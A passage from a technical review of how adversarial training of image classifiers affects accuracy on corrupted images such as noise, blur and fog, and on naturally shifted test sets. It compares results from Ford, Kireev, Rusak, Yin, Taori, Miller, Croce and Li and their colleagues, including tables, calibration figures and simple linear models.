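| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |

Accuracy was higher on eight of the 15 corruptions and lower on seven. As Ford and colleagues had predicted, it improved on all the noise corruptions, including shot noise, which imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. For blur, most of the gain came from glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. Accuracy fell slightly on motion and defocus blur, which a camera on a moving car is more likely to produce.

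The losses grew with severity. At the lightest contrast change, the ordinary network scored 94.7% and the adversarially trained one 86.7%. Adversarial training with this budget lowers accuracy on clean images by roughly the same eight points. At the most severe contrast change, the scores were 85.7% and 55.3%, so the adversarially trained network made about three times as many errors. In the most severe fog, the scores were 76.6% and 44.2%.

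On ImageNet-C, adversarially trained networks had lower average accuracy than ordinary ones. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested adversarially trained networks that other groups had made. Accuracy was 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 29.1% for an adversarially trained one. For ResNet-152, the figures were 45.0% and 35.0%, but the adversarially trained version had an extra denoising layer, so training was not the only difference.

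Much of this loss reflects lower accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. Without the four weather effects, each network's average accuracy on corrupted images was about 49% of its clean accuracy, which fits the roughly constant ratio that Moayeri and colleagues found. The adversarially trained network did worse on weather than that ratio would suggest, mainly because its accuracy in fog was 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy on images with altered contrast was also much lower, at 7.8% compared with 39.1%, but gains on pixelation and JPEG compression partly offset this in the non-weather average.

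An early positive result on a smaller version of ImageNet-C is weak evidence that adversarial training helps against corruptions. Rusak and colleagues note that it came from adversarial logit pairing, the defence that failed when Engstrom and colleagues ran longer attacks. Adversarial robustness was therefore probably not what improved the accuracy on corrupted images.

Measured robustness also depends on the image files used. The published ImageNet-C images were JPEG-compressed after the corruption was applied, which added faint artefacts. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise directly and 10% on the published files, though people can hardly see the difference. Compression also made the loss from noise training look smaller in fog. At the highest severity, noise training lowered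 accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% when the fog was applied directly, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the published files.

### The size of the training budget

Earlier studies mostly used existing adversarially trained networks, whose developers had chosen budgets for resisting attacks. Kireev and colleagues instead trained a small network, ResNet-18, with many different budgets. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. An l∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Larger budgets reduce accuracy on clean images more, and at some point this loss outweighs the gain in robustness.

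The same thing happens with l2 budgets, where 0.5 is the usual choice for CIFAR-10:

| Corruption | No adversarial training | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
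| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The best average comes at a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual one. A developer who picked the network with the highest adversarial accuracy at the usual budget would therefore pick the wrong network for corrupted images. The best budget also depends on the corruption. It was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

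Adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast even at the smallest budget, and each larger budget lowered it further. Kireev and colleagues report that adversarial training helps with every category of corruption, but their figures for individual corruptions contradict this for weather. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy improves in frost and snow but falls by 11 points in fog, enough to slightly lower the average over the four weather effects. Even that average understates the harm to a network meant for foggy roads.

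About two thirds of the gain at a budget of 0.1 came from the three noise corruptions, where average accuracy rose from 53% to 82%. On the other twelve corruptions, the average rose from 80% to 84%.

Even at the same budget of 8/255, Ford and colleagues saw a gain of 4.6 points and Kireev and colleagues a loss of 0.8. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network design and training settings. When they repeated their tests with Ford and colleagues' larger network design and again chose the best budget, l∞ training raised accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8%.

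A smaller budget helps less on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with adversarial training at the best l∞ budget and 48.4% at the best l2 budget. The l2-trained network was slightly worse than the ordinary one at the lightest severity (70.1% against 70.9%) and better at the heaviest (27.9% against 25.4%). Choosing the budget well avoided the ten-point losses that Rusak and colleagues saw on the full ImageNet, but it added less than one point over ordinary training.

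### Why training on random noise can fail

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images is another way to prepare a network for noise, and it takes less compute than adversarial training. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every training image, the best network trained this way scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for l2 adversarial training.

In their explanation, the noisy copies of an image lie near a sphere around it, with a radius of 2.77 for a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05. Training on these copies lowers the average loss on the sphere but does not limit the loss inside it, where the clean image and its mildly corrupted versions lie. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss anywhere in a ball around the image, so it also covers the interior, though the ball that worked best had a radius of only 0.1.

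Kireev and colleagues measured the loss at different noise levels on 1,000 test images. For the network trained with noise of σ = 0.05, the loss was lowest near that level and rose at both lower and higher levels, so the network had adapted to one amount of noise. The adversarially trained network's loss had no such dip.

A simple remedy is to leave half of each training batch clean. With this change, noise training reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, above adversarial training's 83.4%. The comparison favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the tested corruptions. Without the three noise corruptions, both methods average about 84%, so adversarial training had no advantage over noise training on blur, weather and digital effects.

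The share of training images that get noise matters more on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to every image gave 46.7% accuracy, lower than ordinary training, while adding it to half of them gave 55.2%. Some earlier reports that training with noise barely helps may therefore reflect how much noise the researchers used and how many of the images they added it to.

Rusak and colleagues also kept half of each batch clean. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on noise with σ = 0.5, which raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%. They then combined noise with a worst-case search. A second network, the generator, was trained to produce the noise that caused the most classification errors, while the classifier was trained to classify the noisy images correctly. The generator had to draw the noise for each pixel independently, so training could change the distribution of the noise but couldn't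 tailor a pattern to a particular image. The researchers periodically replaced the generator with a new one and kept training the classifier on noise from old ones so that it stayed robust to them.

This method reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Without the noise corruptions it reached 47.7%, against 42.3% for the ordinary network. Clean accuracy stayed at 76%. Accuracy in fog was 44%, against 46% for the ordinary network, a much smaller drop than the earlier collapse to 5.8%. A worst-case search evidently need not ruin performance in fog if it covers distributions of noise instead of tailored changes to each image. Another version let neighbouring pixels vary together, which is a step towards training on learned models of snow and rain. It raised accuracy on the snow corruption from 36% to 39%.

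Training on noise also made networks somewhat harder to attack. At an l2 budget of 0.12, adversarial accuracy was 41.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 50.1% for the one trained on worst-case noise and 58.1% for the adversarially trained one. This supports the link Ford and colleagues proposed, but mainly in one direction, because the adversarially trained network was the least accurate of the three on corrupted images.

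### Fine detail and broad changes

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain the difference between noise and fog in terms of spatial frequency. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp edges. Most of the energy in a natural image is at low frequencies.

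For a corruption C that turns an image x into C(x), the share of the change at high frequencies is

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where H removes everything but the high frequencies. The share is large for noise and for many kinds of blur, which damages edges. It is small for fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which would help with the first group and hurt with the second.

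Suppose a network detects broad patterns by averaging colour over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each value by about 25 of its 255 steps. Because the changes are independent, averaging 16 of them divides the typical error by √16, to about 6 steps. The averaging removes most of the noise but preserves the outline of a dark bird against a bright sky. It also removes the texture of the feathers, which the noise had already obscured.

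If fog brightens every pixel in the block by 25 steps, the average also rises by 25 steps. Averaging therefore loses the detail in the feathers without removing any of the fog's effect. A network that still used fine detail could compare neighbouring pixels, whose difference stays the same when both brighten equally.

Lower contrast works differently, because it moves every value towards the image's mean colour m. If the remaining contrast is c, the change is

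C(x) − x = −(1 − c)(x − m)

which is a weakened negative of the image itself. Its energy therefore lies mainly at low frequencies, as the image's does. There may be another reason why adversarially trained networks do badly here. If contrast falls to a tenth, a difference of 60 steps between a bird and the sky becomes 6 steps. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps could erase such a difference, so adversarial training discourages the network from relying on it. The experiments don't isolate this effect, but it would help explain why the losses grow with both the severity and the budget.

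Yin and colleagues tested the frequency account by adding single waves, each with an l2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images and recording how often each frequency caused errors. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the lowest ones. They then added random noise with an l2 norm of 8, restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

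In the most informative test, Yin and colleagues trained a network without any adversarial attack, using a filter that removed high frequencies from every image. Compared with ordinary training, the filter raised accuracy from 57% to 88% on glass blur but lowered it from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% at low contrast. Removing fine detail is therefore enough to produce much the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies instead of high ones raised accuracy in fog from 57% to 65%.

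### Where the frequency account fails

If sensitivity to low frequencies caused the errors in fog, training on low-frequency noise should reduce them. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest.

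Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because images contain little energy there, but that it needs the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes at low frequencies destroy the statistics of natural images. Fog also has a structure that its average strength at each frequency doesn't capture. Two corruptions with identical frequency profiles can look different and need different kinds of robustness.

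The ImageNet results of Rusak and colleagues are also difficult for the account, which predicts that adversarial training should help with noise and defocus blur. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.3% to 20.5% on Gaussian noise and from 38.7% to 21.4% on defocus blur. The model's lower clean accuracy may have cancelled any benefit, though the loss on defocus blur looks too large for that. Yin and colleagues' frequency tests on ImageNet used noise training and filters, so their direct evidence about adversarial training comes from CIFAR-10.

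Training can improve accuracy on noise without reducing it in fog. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of ordinary edits, such as rotations and colour changes, to the training images. Its developers tuned it for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits because the CIFAR-10-C benchmark tests both, and it still raised average accuracy on the benchmark from 77% to 86%. Accuracy rose on noise, in fog (from 90% to 95%) and at low contrast (from 82% to 95%), and fell only on pixelated images.

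Adversarial training can also be combined with data augmentation methods such as AugMix, which mixes chains of image edits. One version of AugMix adds a penalty when the network's predictions for differently edited copies of an image disagree. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, this version scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on the corrupted ImageNet-100, well above adversarial training alone. Adding a form of adversarial training that also perturbs signals inside the network raised the scores to 89.6% and 61.1%. Some AugMix edits resemble the tested corruptions, so these scores may somewhat overstate its robustness.

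### Separate normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using the mean and spread recorded during training. Adversarial images shift these statistics. AdvProp, a method from 2020, trains on clean and adversarial images together but gives each kind its own normalisation layers. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

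By its average score, AdvProp hardly seems worth the trouble. Kireev and colleagues measured 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, against 82.7% for plain l∞ training with a small budget, and AdvProp can take up to 50% longer to train. The individual corruptions give a different picture:

| Test | Ordinary training | l2 adversarial training, budget 0.1 | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.1% | 93.6% | 94.7% |
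| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 88.2% |

AdvProp kept most of the gain on noise and avoided almost all of the loss in fog but less than half of the loss at low contrast. The loss in fog therefore depends on how a developer uses adversarial images in training.

### What the averages hide

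Even with the same network and the same images, the choice of average can decide whether adversarial training helps. The mean corruption error (mCE) compares a network f with a reference network f₀. For each corruption, it adds up the error rates over the five severities, divides by the reference network's total, and then averages these ratios:

mCE = (1/K) Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f₀) ]

where K is the number of corruptions and Eₖ,ₛ is the error rate on corruption k at severity s. A value below 100% favours f. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, yet its mCE was 108%, which is worse than the ordinary network's.

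Both figures are correct. The ordinary network made few errors in fog, so the rise from 10% to 27% was a 2.7-fold increase. It made many errors on glass blur, so a larger absolute change, from 43% to 20%, cut the error rate by only a little over half. The mCE gives extra weight to conditions that the reference network already handled well.

Neither average reflects the mix of images in deployment, where most are usually clean. In the same tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on clean images and raised it by 15.0 points on images with shot noise. If a system received only these two kinds of image, more than 37% would have to be noisy before the training reduced errors overall. With the l2 budget of 0.1 that Kireev and colleagues preferred, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on clean images and rose by 26.3 on shot noise, which lowers the threshold to about 5%.

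Fog can also change whether adversarial training helps overall. The network trained with a budget of 0.1 gains 8.8 points on CIFAR-10-C as a whole. But on a hypothetical mix of 93% clean images, 5% fog and 2% shot noise, it loses about 1.4 points, using each corruption's accuracy averaged over all severities.

### Comparisons across many networks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) measured the accuracy of dozens of published CIFAR-10 networks under three kinds of shift: CIFAR-10-C; CIFAR-10.1, a newly gathered test set for the same classes; and CINIC-10, which draws images from another source. Networks with higher adversarial accuracy tended to have higher accuracy under all three. On CIFAR-10-C, the robust networks, especially those trained against l2 attacks, often did much better than ordinarily trained ones.

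This correlation doesn't show that resistance to attacks caused the improvement. Croce and colleagues note that networks with higher adversarial accuracy often also have higher standard accuracy. Some of the best networks also had extra training data. Either could raise accuracy under shift even if adversarial robustness contributed nothing. The correlation also uses accuracy averaged over corruptions, which can rise while accuracy in fog falls. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

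### Confidence on corrupted images

A system that slows down or asks for help when unsure needs reliable confidence scores as well as correct answers. The usual measure of this reliability is expected calibration error. The tester groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size.

Kireev and colleagues found that small-budget adversarial training reduced this error on CIFAR-10-C from 16.6% to 10.5%. The networks were still overconfident, but less so. On the corrupted ImageNet-100, l2 training reduced the error slightly, from 10.0% to 9.4%, but l∞ training raised it to 12.4%.

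Croce and colleagues found that most networks adversarially trained with the usual l∞ budget were underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images. The networks' calibration error averaged 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. A car that slowed down whenever such a network's confidence dropped would slow down too often, even in clear weather. Rescaling the confidence scores after training removed much of the difference, but not all.

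### Simulated and real weather

Software adds the fog, frost and snow in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C to finished photographs. It doesn't account for how far away objects are, whereas real fog hides a distant sign and leaves a nearby one fairly clear. Real snow also covers lane markings and changes how people drive, and a filter over a clear photograph can't reproduce those effects.

There is some evidence that robustness to synthetic blur carries over to real blur. Kireev and colleagues cite later work by Hendrycks and colleagues in which greater robustness to synthetic blur also helped on photographs that were blurred when they were taken. They also cite Taori and colleagues, who found that gains on synthetic shifts don't necessarily transfer to real ones. Adversarially trained networks seem to do worse on images when a corruption lowers contrast and changes neighbouring pixels together. Real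 fog does both, so a loss in real fog is plausible. The size of that loss has to be measured on images recorded in fog, since losses in simulated fog range from 0.3 points with AdvProp to 40 points with an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

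## Whether adversarial robustness predicts accuracy on naturally collected images

The half-space formula and the worst-case bound apply only to altered copies of test images, so they don't cover a new photograph of a different kettle in a different kitchen. Taori and colleagues therefore approached the question statistically. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and checked whether the networks that resist attacks also do better than expected on natural images.

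### The trend across 204 networks

The collection includes 78 networks with ordinary training, 86 with a treatment meant to improve robustness (such as adversarial training or special data augmentation), and 30 trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The attacks were four versions of 100-step PGD, with fairly small budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 in the l∞ norm and 0.1 and 0.5 in the l2 norm.

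Taori and colleagues first found the trend β for ordinary networks by converting each accuracy a to the logit scale, ln(a / (1 − a)), and fitting a straight line. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

The lines fit very well: R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 1.00 (after rounding) for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. The ordinary networks ranged from AlexNet, designed in 2012, to much newer and more accurate ones, and a network's design made little difference beyond its effect on standard accuracy.

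The second step was to see which treated networks lie above the line, and whether they are the ones that do well on synthetic tests. The table excludes ordinary networks and gives the Pearson correlation between effective robustness on each natural shift and robustness to corruptions or attacks, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
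|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (re-created test set) | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |

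(The last two rows come from a slightly different calculation, which changes the first four rows by at most 0.07.)

On ImageNetV2, robustness to attacks does not predict effective robustness. For example, the collection includes VGG-11, an ordinary network of an older design, and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Their standard accuracies are almost equal, at 70.4% and 70.3%. Averaged over the four attacks, VGG-11 has an accuracy of 18% and the ResNet-50 has 64%, yet their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.1 and +0.3 points, respectively.

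The correlation may be low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies so little, from about −1.4 to +2.1 points across the whole collection. The test set has 10,000 images, so chance alone can move a network's accuracy by about half a point, which weakens any correlation. Even if noise hides a stronger correlation, the gain in effective robustness is too small to make up for the standard accuracy lost through adversarial training. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l∞ budget of 4/255 had an effective robustness of +0.5 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary version, but its standard accuracy was 62.4% instead of 76.1%.

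The correlation for ObjectNet is weak, but its negative sign is what Moayeri and colleagues would expect if adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds.

The two video collections give higher values. For single frames, the highest are 0.61 and 0.52, both for corruptions rather than attacks. This is plausible because video frames are often blurred or compressed. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images, for example, gained 6.3 points in relative robustness on single frames from YTBB-Robust, which consists of YouTube videos. The video results are less certain than those for ImageNetV2 because the collections have only 1,109 and 2,530 test images, and the YTBB-Robust categories don't match ImageNet's very well.

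A high correlation also doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help. Robustness to altered brightness had the highest correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of all the synthetic tests, at 0.56 for one version of the brightness test. But when Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with altered brightness, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.3 points, practically the same as without that training.

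### Natural shifts on which adversarial training helps

The correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 with robustness to attacks are for consistency shifts, in which a network has to classify every frame in a set of near-identical video frames correctly. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Effective robustness here is measured against networks with the same accuracy on single frames, so adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than others when tested on the worst of a frame's neighbours instead of the frame alone.

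They also started from lower accuracy. For networks built on ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. A developer who wanted the fewest errors on the worst frame would therefore choose the ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and have little reason to prefer either kind of network for YTBB-Robust.

This shift resembles an attack in that neighbouring frames differ by a slight movement, a change in the light or some compression noise, and the score depends on the worst of them. Adversarial training makes a network's output change more slowly as the input changes. The correlations with individual corruptions fit this explanation. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, effective robustness to the consistency shift had a correlation of 0.80 with effective robustness to JPEG compression, and about 0.7 with effective robustness to several kinds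 of noise. For fog and low contrast the correlation was about −0.6, so networks that did better than expected in simulated fog tended to do worse than expected across video frames. This is probably because the collection contains many adversarially trained networks, which withstand small changes but do badly in fog.

A network can also gain this stability without training on attacks. Noisy Student is a large network that learned from 300 million extra images labeled by an earlier network. It had the highest standard accuracy in the collection, at 88.3%, and its effective robustness on the two consistency shifts was 2.4 and 7.4 points.

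The clearest benefit from adversarial training is on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network was 22.7 points more accurate than the trend predicted (its effective robustness) and 5.7 points more accurate than its unmodified version (its relative robustness). The network also had extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals, which may explain some of the gain. AdvProp, which keeps separate normalisation statistics for adversarial images, reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any network trained without extra data.

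Adversarial training probably helps on renditions because it changes which features a network uses. Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks depend less on texture and recognise more silhouettes, and a bronze dog has the outline of a dog but no fur. The renditions lie outside the perturbation budget, since no small perturbation turns a photograph of a dog into a sculpture of one. If this explanation is right, other ways of changing the features should also help. DeepAugment does this without attacks, by training on images that a second, randomly damaged network has distorted. Combined with AugMix, it gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached up to 29.1 points, although those images may well include paintings and sculptures.

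Even on ImageNet-R, adversarial accuracy poorly predicts how much a network will benefit, with a correlation of only 0.30. Neither explanation applies to ObjectNet. A kettle on a bed keeps its texture, and the background and viewpoint change far more than they would between two video frames.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied how widely such trends hold. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. They put each accuracy a on the scale Φ⁻¹(a), which is similar to the logit scale.

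| Training data | Shifted test data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 in simulated fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from some camera locations | Photographs from new locations | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the others |
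| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

When models fall close to the line, longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings move a model along the line but not off it. Its standard accuracy is then enough to predict its accuracy after the shift, and adversarial accuracy adds almost nothing to the prediction.

A simple model explains why there should be a line. In this model, the labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common, and inputs with label y are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random unit vector, and σ to γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ labels an input x with the sign of θ · x.

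1. On the original data, the classifier's accuracy is Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ), by the same reasoning as for noise and a flat boundary.
2. After the shift, its accuracy is Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) ).
3. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

4. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. For a random direction in n dimensions, it is typically about 1/√n. The second term therefore almost vanishes, and all classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

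With α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and 3,072 dimensions, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the original data should have 87.5% accuracy after the shift. The random direction typically changes this by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The argument requires that Δ not depend on the classifiers. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction of Δ. In the example, a classifier whose weights point directly against Δ falls to 74% accuracy, while another with the same standard accuracy and weights at right angles to Δ stays at 87.5%. The factor of √n between a random direction and the worst one also separates random noise from a chosen perturbation in the half-space model.

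The usual adversarial test tailors the attack to each model. For linear classifiers and an l2 budget, this lowers every score by the same amount on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so the points would still form a line. Under an l∞ attack, the points no longer form a line, even in this simple setting. The attack's effect is proportional to ‖θ‖₁ / ‖θ‖₂, which is small for a classifier that relies on a few inputs and large for one that spreads its weights evenly. Two such classifiers can be equally accurate on ordinary data.

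The departure is obvious in real networks, even without theory. Adversarial training gives substantial adversarial accuracy, while ordinary training usually gives little or none, however accurate the network is on clean images. Networks with the same standard accuracy can therefore differ greatly in adversarial accuracy but have similar accuracy on ImageNetV2, like the two networks with about 70%.

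Where accuracy under shift does not follow the linear trend, standard accuracy is not enough to predict it, and another measurement could help. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is one such case, and it is also the corruption for which Ford and colleagues give a reason to expect adversarial robustness to help. Miller and colleagues traced the poor fit to the shape of the noise. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it varied most where the images vary most, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

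Another exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which the model has to detect breast cancer. Different hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Developers of such a system need evidence beyond the standard test. They could get it by testing on slides from the new hospital, but this result is no evidence that an adversarial test would provide it.

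### Whether adversarial accuracy survives a shift

Developers who cite adversarial accuracy as evidence about attacks, its proper use, face a similar problem, because attackers can use images unlike those in the test set. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured adversarial accuracy on shifted images, such as photographs from a different source or images with simulated fog. They kept their attacks within the perturbation budget that the networks had been trained for.

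The benchmark has 23 shifts of this kind: the 15 common corruptions, four natural collections for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. It also applies six attacks to standard images, all different from the attack used in training. Two of these use a larger perturbation budget or another norm. The other four, which include recolouring an image and bending it, have no lp limit. Li and colleagues tested 706 networks, 187 of them from earlier work.

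| Networks trained for | Average loss of adversarial accuracy on shifted images | Average loss under unfamiliar attacks | Predicted ceiling on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ budget 8/255 | 18 points | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 budget 0.5 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, l∞ budget 4/255 | 27 points | 22 points | 43% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 network's adversarial accuracy fell from 70.7% on standard images to 44.4% on shifted ones. Its ordinary accuracy fell less, from 93.2% to 76.0%. Across the CIFAR-10 networks trained for that budget, fog lowered adversarial accuracy by 30 points and low contrast by 32, both more than the average shift did. A security claim based on the standard test set would therefore be far too optimistic for a camera in fog.

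Networks mostly keep their ranking by adversarial accuracy under distribution shift. For most shifts, adversarial accuracy after the shift was close to a linear function of adversarial accuracy before it, with an R² above 0.9. The fit was worse for noise, fog, contrast and renditions, and some networks failed badly. One published method lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd place to 57th on the full benchmark.

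The predicted ceilings in the table come from extending each line to a network with perfect adversarial accuracy on standard images. The best real networks are far from that point, so the extrapolation may not hold. The slopes are more reliable, and some are very low. For ImageNet images in fog, the slope was about 0.1, so a ten-point improvement on the standard adversarial test came with an improvement of only about one point in fog.

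Li and colleagues also compared adversarial accuracy on standard images with ordinary accuracy on shifted ones, the comparison that matters most for ordinary reliability. They found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. This seems to conflict with the finding of Croce and colleagues that networks with higher adversarial accuracy tended to do better under shift. Li and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to differences in how networks trade accuracy for robustness. A collection of networks will show a correlation if the most robust ones are also the most accurate, as was often the case for Croce and colleagues, but a more varied collection may not.

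Some networks show how completely the two can come apart:

| Network | Accuracy, standard images | Accuracy, shifted images | Adversarial accuracy, standard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, a leading method for common corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| PLAT, the small-budget adversarial training of Kireev and colleagues | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |

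The attack's budget was 8/255, much larger than PLAT's training allows for. The networks also differ in design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. But a developer who used adversarial accuracy to choose among these three networks for ordinary use would pick the one that makes about twice as many errors on shifted images.

Adversarial training did make standard accuracy a better predictor of accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy barely predicted accuracy under noise among ordinary networks, but R² was about 0.8 among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise harms ordinary networks to very different degrees and that adversarial training removes much of this harm.

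### Large pretrained models

Most of these networks learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images or from smaller collections. Many current vision models first learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images. In the linear model of Miller and colleagues, extra images can put a classifier above the line because they may contain information about the direction of the shift.

The effect depends on how the developer uses the pretrained model. CLIP is trained on images and their captions, and it can classify pictures into classes described in words without further training. Two CLIP models used this way on CIFAR-10 and its re-creation lay slightly above the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both test sets but stayed on the line. But pretraining on ImageNet led to a different line for wildlife photographs.

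More data doesn't guarantee effective robustness either. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness of 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images and −0.2 for one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection. Researchers who claim that adversarial training at scale helps with natural shifts therefore have to separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the data.

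*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adversarially trained a large transformer on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about 1.4 billion images. The model raised the best known accuracy under attack on ImageNet by 11.4 points for l∞ attacks, 14.2 for l2 and 12.9 for l1. Its reported accuracy is 83.9% on clean images, 71.0% under l∞ attacks, 70.4% under l2 and 46.7% under l1. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76% on clean images, so an adversarially trained model no longer has to be inaccurate by the standards of 2020.

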